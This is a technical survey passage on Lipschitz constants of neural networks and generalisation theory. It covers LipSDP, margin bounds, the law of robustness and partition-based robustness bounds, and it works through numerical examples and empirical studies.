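The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. The bound has been loose partly because of wrong constants for the activation functions. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used 1 for the sigmoid, whose steepest slope is 1/4. With ten sigmoid layers, that mistake alone makes the product about a million times too large.

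Fazlyab and colleagues obtained much tighter upper limits in 2019 with a method called LipSDP. Take a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and two inputs that differ by $a$. The weighted sums in the hidden layer differ by $W_1a$. Let $b$ be the difference between the hidden layer's outputs. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so $b_i$ lies between 0 and $(W_1a)_i$, and therefore $b_i\,((W_1a)_i-b_i)\ge 0$ for every unit $i$. Now look for the smallest $L$ for which some numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$ satisfy

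$$L^2\|a\|^2-\|W_2b\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i\,\big((W_1a)_i-b_i\big)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for all vectors } a \text{ and } b.$$

The sum is never negative for differences that can occur, so the network's outputs then differ by at most $L\|a\|$. Finding the smallest such $L$ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably at moderate sizes.

For the earlier example network, with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, setting $L=2$ and $\lambda=(1,4)$ makes the left-hand side $(2a_1-b_1)^2+4(a_2-b_2)^2$, which is never negative. So the method certifies the exact constant, 2, while the product of the layer norms is 4.

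The semidefinite program can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant, because it treats the units separately. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The program gives 2, which would be the slope if both units could be on at once, but each unit is off whenever the other is on.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reduces this looseness by certifying one ball of inputs at a time. For inputs between 2 and 4, for example, the first unit above is always on and the second is always off, so their slopes are fixed at 1 and 0 and the certified constant is 1. For deeper networks, the algorithm narrows the range of slopes for each unit layer by layer. It also replaces LipSDP's single large problem, which becomes very slow to solve for deep networks, with a sequence of small ones, so computation grows only in proportion to depth.

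The local version of the margin theorem needs a certificate of this kind, which bounds the norm of the Jacobian throughout a ball around a training point. Xu and Sivaranjani found that the certified constant approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre when the ball is small enough. But a small ball certifies only a small margin, and every training point needs its own computation.

### How far apart the estimates are

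Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared simple lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks trained without explicit regularisation. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm on the training points, was 135.8, and the upper bound, the product of the layer norms, was 389.1. With only two dimensions, they could also sample a million inputs across the whole square, and the largest Jacobian norm there was 144.2. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it.

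For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet, the product exceeded the Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already of order $10^{27}$ before training. The margin bound scales as $L^{k/2}$, so at $k=26$ using the product instead of the Jacobian norm would multiply the bound by about $10^{520}$.

Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant on and around the data lies close to the lower limit. They tested this on an 18-layer residual network by taking the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and measuring the norms on a million mixtures of them. The norms were larger than on the original images, but by less than a factor of 2. Evaluating a network on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower limit only slightly. This is good evidence about typical behaviour between images, but the margin theorem depends on the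 steepest point in the ball around each training image, which sampling can miss.

On a dataset as large as ImageNet, even the lower limit takes almost as much computation as training the network, because it requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh used a subset of 200,000 images. For vision transformers they could report only lower limits, because standard attention layers multiply functions of the input together and have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

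The largest Jacobian norm also depends on the data used to measure it. As the weight-normalised networks of Sokolić and colleagues got deeper, it fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The softmax may explain both the rise and the fall, since it is steepest where the network gives two classes about equal probability, as it does for some test images.

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalisation layers help networks generalise by making the Lipschitz constant much smaller. But in Sokolić and colleagues' experiment, the product of the layers' norms grew with depth despite weight normalisation.

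### Training time and width

Training makes networks steeper. On MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals, Khromov and Singh saw the largest Jacobian norm on the training data grow 63-fold in a network with hidden layers of 256 units and 40-fold in one with 65,536 units per layer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages networks to scale up their outputs, which doesn't affect the margin bound because it raises $s$ as much as $L$. Scaling can't explain all of the growth, though, because $L$ grew in a similar way under squared loss, whose targets fix the size of the outputs.

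The dependence on width is more favourable to the theory. As networks get wider, test loss often rises to a peak near the width at which the network can just fit the training set and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The average Jacobian norm, the largest Jacobian norm and the product of layer norms all peaked at about the same width as the test loss. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for residual networks on CIFAR-10.

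Wide networks fit the data more smoothly than networks barely large enough to fit it, even without a penalty on the Jacobian. Khromov and Singh suggest that this may be why explicit control of the Lipschitz constant has had little practical impact. They also give a partial theoretical reason by bounding the part of the test loss that comes from the random initialisation by a constant plus a multiple of the squared Lipschitz constant. That part of the loss and the squared Lipschitz constant followed similar trends across widths. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large Lipschitz constant doesn't have to make that part of the loss large.

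### Sensitivity and the generalisation gap

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the link between the Jacobian and generalisation on a much larger scale than Sokolić and colleagues had. They trained thousands of fully connected networks with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, varying the activation function, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, they kept the 2,160 networks that reached 100% training accuracy, so that differences in test accuracy were differences in the generalisation gap.

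They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after the softmax, averaged over test images. This average correlated with the generalisation gap on all four image datasets. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. True labels, data augmentation, ReLU (instead of an activation function that levels off) and small batches (instead of the full training set at each step) each gave a smaller gap and a smaller average Jacobian norm.

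Another experiment measured the Jacobian norm along a closed curve through three MNIST training images. The norm dropped sharply near each image and was higher in between. Along random curves far from the data, it was roughly constant. This supports using a local constant in the theory, because a network can be much steeper away from the data than near it.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence for the margin bound than it looks. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the score difference by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ and 0.001 at $p=0.999$. Two networks that are equally steep before the softmax can therefore differ 240-fold in this measure because one is more confident. A network that is often unsure about test images is also likely to be wrong more often, whatever its margins are. Novak and colleagues tried the Jacobian before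 the softmax and found it less predictive of test performance.

Individual images show the same effect. Most images with the largest Jacobian norms were misclassified. But some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, because the network was confidently wrong about them.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the comparison to convolutional networks. Sensitivity to random changes in the input again predicted test loss, even when measured before training, so it could help choose between architectures using little compute. This also means that at least part of the correlation comes from the architecture and not from changes to the margins during training. Dropout lowered both the sensitivity and the test loss in these experiments, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found that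 dropout gave the best accuracy and the largest Jacobian norm.

### Layer norms rank networks in the wrong order

The product of layer norms did much worse in Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven aspects of training and architecture, with three values for each, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss would predict part of the generalisation gap. With repeated runs and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures.

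They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly by generalisation gap and $-1$ if it ranks every pair incorrectly. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs are ranked correctly.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |
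| Inverse of the score gap | 0.124 | 56% |
| Path norm (combines weights along every path from input to output) | 0.373 | 69% |
| Best sharpness measure (how easily changes to the weights raise the training loss) | 0.484 | 74% |
| True gap with random noise of 0.02 added | 0.714 | 86% |

The spectral bound was wrong for 77% of the pairs, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven settings separately. The correlation was lowest for depth, at $-0.908$, since deeper networks had larger products and smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out or changing parts of the bound, but this didn't improve it much. Raising $L/s$ to the power $k/2$, as the margin bound does, can't help either, because it doesn't change the order of the networks.

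These results count against the product of layer norms, but they don't settle the case of the Jacobian, because the main comparison didn't include the Jacobian with respect to the input. Its measures concern the size of the weights, the score gaps and the effect of changing the weights. Sharpness did best, and Ma and Ying's weight-gradient argument connects it to the input Jacobian, so its success is at least compatible with the theory.

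An average correlation can hide cases in which a measure fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) retested 24 of these measures with 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. A position paper, *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), tests margin, norm and sharpness measures on three larger architectures and concludes that many are fragile.

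*Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) reports a positive result for the product of spectral norms. It studies networks whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger products went with larger generalisation gaps. But each data point was one epoch of training, and both quantities tend to grow during training, so we can't conclude from this correlation whether, of two fully trained networks, the one with the smaller product generalises better.

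### What noisy labels do to the margin

If some training labels are wrong and the network fits them anyway, the margin has to shrink as data are added. Suppose that $n$ points are uniform on a $k$-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. A typical point is about $\frac12n^{-1/k}$ from its nearest neighbour. If the point is mislabelled, that neighbour probably has a different label, so the smallest margin is at most about half that distance, or $\frac14n^{-1/k}$. Covering the cube with cells of that width takes at least $4^k n$ cells. The bound depends on $K/n$, where $K$ is the number of cells, so it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. At $k=10$ there are at least a million cells for every training point.

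Pseudo-robustness, which allows some training points to violate the condition, doesn't fix the bound. The network gives the mislabelled point its wrong label, so every correctly labelled point within distance $\gamma$ of it has a margin below $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, eventually nearly every training point has a mislabelled one within $\gamma$ and violates the condition. With 3.3% of the labels wrong, keeping the share of violating points near 10% requires about $0.3\times2^k n$ cells, which is still more than 300 per training point at $k=10$.

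Part of this is unavoidable, as with the bound for Lipschitz losses, because fitting noise creates a real generalisation gap. But the margin bound is vacuous even where the true gap may be only a few per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted completely random labels. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points with $d$ coordinates. For CIFAR-10 that is only 103,072 parameters. They concluded that a measure that ignores the data, such as the VC dimension, can't explain why the same network generalises well with true labels and not at all with random ones. The margin bound can in principle distinguish the two cases, because the margin depends on the labels.

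On CIFAR-10, though, the spacing of the images explains little of the difference. With ten classes and random labels, 90% of images have a nearest neighbour with a different label. With the true labels, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour classifier puts this figure at about 3% for MNIST but more than half for CIFAR-10. Randomising the labels therefore greatly lowers the upper limit on most margins for MNIST, while for most CIFAR-10 images the limit was already that low. Yet the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 grows from a few percentage points to 90.

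Any margin-based explanation would have to depend on how far the trained networks fall below the upper limit. Novak and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels had a higher average Jacobian norm than those trained with true labels, even though both networks in each pair fitted their training sets perfectly. Lower confidence on test images could explain part of the increase.

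Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. For a given width, the largest Jacobian norm first rose with the fraction of shuffled labels and then fell. They attribute the fall to the network's limited capacity. If the labels are random values of $\pm1$ and the network can't memorise them, its best output is 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

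### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly requires many parameters. Let $p$ be the number of parameters and $d$ the dimension of the inputs, scaled so that they have length about 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in the labels, which lie between $-1$ and 1. If a network's average squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, then with high probability

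$$L \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. (Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the training error is below the noise level, not the $\varepsilon$ of robustness.) With about as many parameters as training points, $L$ must be of order $\sqrt d$. A constant $L$ requires about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many as fitting the data requires.

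For the smallest two-layer network that can fit any labels on CIFAR-10, with its 103,072 parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 39.

The key assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of the input is almost constant over most of the distribution. Formally, for some constant $c$, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

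A distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ and every $t \ge 0$, the probability that $f(x)$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/(2cL^2))$. With $d=3{,}072$ and $c=L=1$, a deviation of 0.1 or more has a probability of at most $4.3\times10^{-7}$. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and suitably scaled Gaussians have this property.

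In outline, the proof takes the labels to be random values of $\pm1$ and fixes a function $f$ before seeing the data. The mean of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry $f$ takes that value with probability at most of order $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the $n$ training points have that label, so the probability that $f$ fits them all is at most of order $e^{-nd/L^2}$ (with constants omitted from the exponents). If each of the $p$ parameters can take $G$ values, there are $G^p$ functions. By the same union argument as in Xu and Mannor's proof, some function can fit the data only if $G^p$ is at least about $e^{nd/L^2}$. Taking logarithms gives $L\ge\sqrt{nd/(p\ln G)}$.

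The theorem also requires the following conditions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and changing them slightly changes the function only slightly. This allows the proof to replace continuous parameters with a finite grid.
- The labels are noisy, since a smooth function with few parameters may fit noiseless labels.
- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry or is a mixture of distributions that do, with far fewer components than training points.
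- The dimension $d$ is large compared with $L^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The result is false without a limit on the size of the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a very complicated activation function. For some value of the parameter, the network fits at least three quarters of the training points, and its Lipschitz constant is only of order $d^{3/2}$ for any number of points up to exponential in $d$. They left open whether the result needs this limit for two-layer networks, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case.

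Isoperimetry matters because without it the probability of a large deviation needn't shrink with $d$. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that the condition improves on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded function, only when $L$ is below $\sqrt{d/c}$. When the inputs satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, which is a weaker condition, Bubeck and Sellke could prove only $L\ge n\sqrt d/p$ up to constants, so a constant $L$ requires $n\sqrt d$ parameters instead of $nd$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the uniform distribution on a convex body.

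The law is close to the best possible for data on a high-dimensional sphere. If $n$ is at most polynomial in $d$, the points are almost surely at least 1 apart. A sum of $n$ bumps, one on each training point, can then fit any labels. Its $L$ does not grow with $n$ or $d$, and it needs $n(d+1)$ parameters for the positions and the labels.

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts $nd$ between $10^6$ and $10^7$. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around $2\times10^5$ parameters, and reached 95% at about $3\times10^6$. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, whereas the robust networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. Also, at dimensions as low as 15, 60,000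 points are too many for $n$ to be treated as polynomial in $d$, so the points crowd together and even $nd$ parameters may not give a small $L$.

Wu and colleagues cover that situation with a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the Lipschitz constant. It holds for any bounded distribution and any number of parameters. With $n=60{,}000$ and $d=10$, this bound is 3.0 before constants, while $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 0.8 for a network with a million parameters.

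In a deep network, the product of the layer norms enters the law only through its logarithm. A product of $10^{40}$ therefore weakens the law by a factor of about 10, but it would make the margin bound vacuous.

### The same inequality as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also read the result as a generalisation bound. For networks with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and a loss that changes no faster than the output, the gap is at most of order

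$$L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

with high probability, leaving out logarithms and terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. This falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, and it is only proportional to $L$, unlike the margin bound. But it grows with the number of parameters. The law of robustness follows from it, because a function that fits noisy labels to $\varepsilon$ below the noise level has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and so $L$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$.

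Once a network has about $nd$ parameters, it can fit noise with a constant $L$, so the bound is no longer informative for such an $L$. For very large networks, a small Lipschitz constant together with a perfect fit is not evidence of generalisation unless something else limits the functions that training can reach.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level is one way to avoid the law. They cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in which stopping early improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Compressing a large smooth network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because the small network has too few parameters.

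### Robust generalisation

The law of robustness concerns the training error and $L$, while people who care about attacks want a low error on new inputs that an attacker has altered. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between these a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues take a first step, using the squared loss at the worst input within distance $\rho$ of each example. Moving an input by $\rho$ changes the prediction by at most $L\rho$, so if a network has ordinary training loss $t$, its worst-case training loss is at most $(\sqrt t+L\rho)^2$. Its worst-case loss on new data is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Therefore

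$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-(\sqrt t+L\rho)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.13$, a perfect fit and $L\rho=0.2$, the robust gap is at least 0.09. The inequality gives no information once $L\rho$ exceeds 0.36.

More and colleagues then combine this with an upper bound on the robust gap for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$. They conclude that $L$ must still grow as $n^{1/d}$, as it does for the ordinary loss. When they consider only functions with a small worst-case loss, their lower bound on $L$ also depends on $\rho$. For fixed $\rho$, this bound levels off at order $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows.

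That levelling off comes from the method of proof and doesn't mean that robust networks can be smoother. The ordinary training loss is still assumed to be below the noise level, so the result of Wu and colleagues applies to the same networks, and $L$ must grow as $n^{1/d}$ whatever $\rho$ is. At a fixed $\rho$, $L\rho$ therefore eventually becomes too large for the inequality above to be informative. Beyond that point, the argument doesn't show whether these networks generalise well or badly under attack.

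## Sharper bounds from the same partition argument

The margin bound and the bound for Lipschitz losses both come from Xu and Mannor's theorem, so both have its two weak terms. The square-root term grows with the number of cells $K$, including cells where data almost never fall, and a single cell where the loss varies widely can make $\varepsilon$ as large as the full range of the loss. Later papers kept the partition and worked on these two terms separately.

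### Counting only the occupied cells

Let $T$ be the number of occupied cells. By Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues, a $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust algorithm satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \varepsilon(S) + M\left[(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right].$$

The constants are larger than in the original theorem, so the new bound is tighter than the old one only if most cells are empty. With 200 cells, 100,000 training points, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term in Xu and Mannor's bound is 0.053. The corresponding term in the new bound is 0.36 if all 200 cells are occupied, and it drops below 0.053 only if at most 5 cells are occupied.

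The new term is below $M$ only if $n$ exceeds about $9.4\,T\ln(2K/\delta)$. For 200 cells, that means about 84 training points per occupied cell.

### Bounding the empty cells through the occupied ones

As before, $p_i$ is the probability of cell $i$, $q_i$ is its share of the training set and $a_i$ is the average loss on new examples there. Robustness still bounds the differences in loss within cells, and the new work concerns the sum of the terms $(p_i - q_i)\,a_i$.

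The empty cells are the difficulty. Their $q_i$ is zero, so the proof has to limit their total probability, and adding up a separate limit for each of them would bring $\sqrt K$ back. Kawaguchi and colleagues go through the occupied cells instead. These contain the whole training set, so their $q_i$ add up to 1, and therefore

$$\sum_{\text{empty}} p_i = 1 - \sum_{\text{occupied}} p_i = \sum_{\text{occupied}} (q_i - p_i).$$

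Suppose the three occupied cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the training points and have probabilities of 49%, 29% and 19%. The empty cells then have a total probability of 3%, however many there are.

It remains to limit how far the frequency of an occupied cell can exceed its probability. For a single cell, the excess is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_i\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

with high probability, except in very improbable cells, where the limit is $2\ln(2K/\delta)/n$. Nobody knows in advance which cells will be occupied, so the proof needs these limits for all $K$ cells, as well as limits on how far a frequency can fall short. This is why $2K$ appears in the logarithm. The $T$ square roots $\sqrt{p_i}$ add up to at most $\sqrt T$, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. The shortfalls in the occupied cells add a similar term with a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the sum gives the theorem.

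None of this contradicts the $\sqrt K$ lower bound of Qian and colleagues, who refuted a 2017 inequality by Agrawal and Jia that would have improved on $\sqrt K$. Agrawal and Jia accepted the correction. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the lower bound describes the worst distribution, which real data may not resemble. Their Lemma 1, an intermediate result, has $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$ where the older inequality has $\sqrt K$. For 200 equally likely cells, both are 14.1. If one cell has 90% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$ is only 5.4.

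### When few cells are occupied

Proposition 3 gives a condition under which $T$ stays small. Sort the cells from most to least probable, and suppose that the $j$-th has probability at most $Ce^{-(j/\beta)^\alpha}$. Then for $\alpha \ge 1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$T \le \beta(\ln n)^{1/\alpha} + \frac{C(e-1)\beta}{\alpha} + \ln(1/\delta).$$

$\beta$ is roughly the number of cells that hold most of the probability. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $C = 0.105$, which is about the smallest $C$ for which the probabilities can add up to 1. Then $T$ is at most 115 for 60,000 training points and 143 for a million. If the partition has a million cells, the new term at 60,000 points is 0.51, compared with 4.8 for Xu and Mannor's term.

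Exponential decay is a strong assumption. If the $j$-th cell instead has probability proportional to $1/j^2$, $T$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and is about 340 at 60,000 points and 1,400 at a million.

For data near a $k$-dimensional surface, $\beta$ is roughly the number of cells that the surface touches, so it still grows exponentially with $k$. In the paper's lasso example, most of the data lie close to a low-dimensional slice of the cube, and the exponent in $T$ is the dimension of the slice, while the exponent in $K$ is the dimension of the cube. Sokolić and colleagues already had the intrinsic dimension in their exponent, but using their formula requires knowing the surface well enough to cover it. With the occupied-cell bound, one can divide the whole cube into a grid and count the occupied cells.

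The logarithm makes the new term large, because $\ln K$ is proportional to the number of coordinates. If the data lie on a two-dimensional sheet inside the 784-dimensional cube of greyscale images, and the sheet touches 100 cells of side 0.1, the new term drops below 1 only after about 1.7 million training points. If we knew those 100 cells in advance, Xu and Mannor's term would be below 1 after 145 points.

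### Occupied cells in real images

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted occupied cells on seven image datasets with three kinds of partition. They plot $K$ next to $T$ and describe the difference as exponential. They don't compute a complete bound for a network, because $\varepsilon$ is the same in the old and new theorems and doesn't affect the comparison.

Their main partition is a grid with cells of side 0.1 in every pixel. For MNIST, $K = 10^{784}$ and $\ln K$ is about 1,805. With 60,000 images, the new term stays below 1 only if $T$ is at most 3. But two handwritten digits almost always differ by more than 0.1 in some pixel, so nearly every image has its own cell and $T$ is close to 60,000. The new term is then about 3,700, far smaller than the old term of about $5\times10^{389}$, but the bound is still vacuous.

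A sharper inequality could not give a useful bound with this partition. The $n$ training images and one new image are interchangeable, so the chance that the new image lands in a cell with no training images equals the expected share of the $n+1$ images that are alone in their cell. If almost all of them are alone, almost every new image lands in a cell with no training images, where robustness doesn't limit the loss.

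The second partition has a set-aside image at the centre of each cell, which leaves 5,000 labelled images for the bound. For MNIST, this makes $K = 55,000$. $T$, the number of occupied cells, was guaranteed to be much smaller than $K$ because 5,000 images can't occupy more than 5,000 cells. Xu and Mannor's term is 3.9. The new term is below 3.9 only if $T$ is at most 288, and below 1 only if $T$ is at most 36.

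For the third partition, Kawaguchi and colleagues project each image to three numbers and lay a grid over the result. They give $K$ as 100, although ten intervals on each of three axes make 1,000 cells, and the number of occupied cells, $T$, is below 30. With $T = 30$ and 60,000 images, the new term is 0.16 for $K = 100$ and 0.19 for $K = 1{,}000$. The old term is 0.049 and 0.15 respectively, so the older theorem is better in both cases. The new term would be smaller only if $T$ were at most 2 for $K = 100$, or 20 for $K = 1{,}000$.

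This partition also makes $\varepsilon$ large. Each of the three numbers is an average of all pixel values with random positive weights, so it is close to the image's mean brightness. The cells therefore group digits by amount of ink, and a 3 can share a cell with an 8. Two images in the same cell can be about as far apart as any two MNIST images, a distance of roughly 10. A loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ can then differ by $10L$ within a cell, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires $L \le 0.01$. The loss would then hardly depend on the image.

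### A version without K

The logarithm of $K$ comes from treating the cells one at a time, and a standard tool of learning theory avoids it. The Rademacher complexity $R$ of a class of functions measures how well the class can match random noise. Give each training point $z_j$ a random sign $\sigma_j = \pm1$, find the function $g$ in the class with the largest value of $\frac1n\sum_j\sigma_j\,g(z_j)$, and average this value over the signs. For functions with values between 0 and 1, a textbook theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for the whole class at once, that the expected value of a function exceeds its sample average by at most

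$$2R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The sum of the terms $(p_i - q_i)\,a_i$ is exactly such an excess, for a function that is constant on each cell. To match the signs, the best such function takes the value 1 on a cell if the signs there add up to a positive number, and 0 otherwise. A cell with $n_i$ training points then contributes at most $\frac12\sqrt{n_i}$ on average. So $2R$ is at most $\frac1n\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}$, which is at most $\sqrt{T/n}$, and

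$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \varepsilon(S) + M\left[\sqrt{\frac Tn} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right].$$

$K$ no longer appears, so the partition can be as fine as one likes. The table compares the terms that the three theorems add to $\varepsilon$, with $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Partition | $n$ | $K$ | $T$ | Xu and Mannor | Kawaguchi and colleagues | Without $K$ |
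|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue squares | 100,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.053 | 0.36 | 0.058 |
| MNIST by brightness | 60,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.039 |
| Two-dimensional sheet in 784 pixels | 60,000 | $10^{784}$ | 100 | $5\times10^{389}$ | 10 | 0.057 |
| MNIST pixel grid | 60,000 | $10^{784}$ | about 60,000 | $5\times10^{389}$ | 3,700 | 1.02 |

The last row stays vacuous, as the argument about the extra image requires.

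Networks that pass their internal signals through a fixed set of codes can benefit most. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention a 2021 design by Liu and co-workers whose discrete bottleneck has size $L^G$, where $L$ is a number of codes, not a Lipschitz constant. If later layers receive only the code, the network treats all inputs with the same code alike. Cells that combine a code with a label then have $\varepsilon = 0$, and if 60,000 training points occupy 1,000 of these cells, the gap is at most 0.15. This bound requires the layers that produce the codes to be trained on other data.

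### Averaging the local constants

None of this changes $\varepsilon$, which still depends on the worst occupied cell. Than and colleagues define $\varepsilon_i$ as the largest difference in loss between a training point in cell $i$ and any other example in that cell. Their Theorem 4 replaces $\varepsilon$ with the average $\sum_i q_i\varepsilon_i$. If the loss has local Lipschitz constant $L_i$ on cell $i$, and no cell is wider than $\gamma$, this average is at most $\gamma\sum_i q_iL_i$.

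Suppose that cells have width 0.1, that 1% of the training points lie in cells where $L_i = 100$, and that $L_i = 2$ everywhere else. The worst cell gives $\varepsilon = 10$, while the average over training points is 0.30. Than and colleagues argue that averaging matters for deep networks because the networks' worst-case constants are so large.

Hou, Kassraie and co-workers had already averaged local constants in *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport* (2023). Their starting point is the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Than and colleagues summarise the bound, leaving out constants. If the loss changes no faster than the network's output, it is

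$$\text{gap} \le \gamma\sum_i q_i\max(1,L_i) + \gamma\max(1,L)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac Kn},$$

where $L_i$ and $L$ are now the local and global Lipschitz constants of the network itself.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $n = 60{,}000$, $L = 100$ and local constants of 2, the first term is 0.2, and the second is only 0.085 because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$. Than and colleagues object to both the global constant and $K$, but $K$ loosens the bound far more. The last term is 0.04 with 100 cells and 408 with the $10^{10}$ cells of a ten-dimensional cube. If that term comes from the difference between cell frequencies and probabilities, as its form suggests, $T$ could replace $K$ there too.

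### One mistake is enough to make ε equal to 1

Under the 0-1 loss, local Lipschitz constants don't help. If a cell contains a misclassified training point and an example the network classifies correctly, then $\varepsilon = 1$. Even good networks make some mistakes, so Than and colleagues conclude that the older bounds are vacuous in practice.

They also prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier if the classes overlap. They define an example as overlapping if no classifier has a positive margin there. As written, no example meets this condition, since a classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited margin at all examples with that label. They evidently mean a region where examples with different labels lie arbitrarily close together. The proof picks two such examples. Any classifier that gives them the same label gets one right and the other wrong,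 so $\varepsilon = 1$ in every cell that contains such a pair, however small the cell.

Pairs of this kind never share a cell if each cell contains only one label. Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval, and each point is red with probability 0.2 on the left half and 0.8 on the right half, and blue otherwise. The best classifier predicts blue on the left and red on the right, and its error rate is 20%.

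- If cells are intervals of width 0.1 and ignore the label, every cell contains correct and incorrect examples. Every $\varepsilon_i$ is 1, so the average is 1 as well and Theorem 4 is also vacuous.
- If we split each interval by label and the point 0.5 lies on the edge between two intervals, the loss is constant in every cell and $\varepsilon = 0$.
- If one interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the decision boundary crosses both of its cells. The worst $\varepsilon_i$ is then 1, but the average is about 0.1.

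Narrower intervals reduce the average further, to about 0.01 at width 0.01. As the number of training points grows, one can shrink the cells, and the bound approaches the true 20%. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the averaged bound, provided the cells separate the labels.

### Bounds for ImageNet networks

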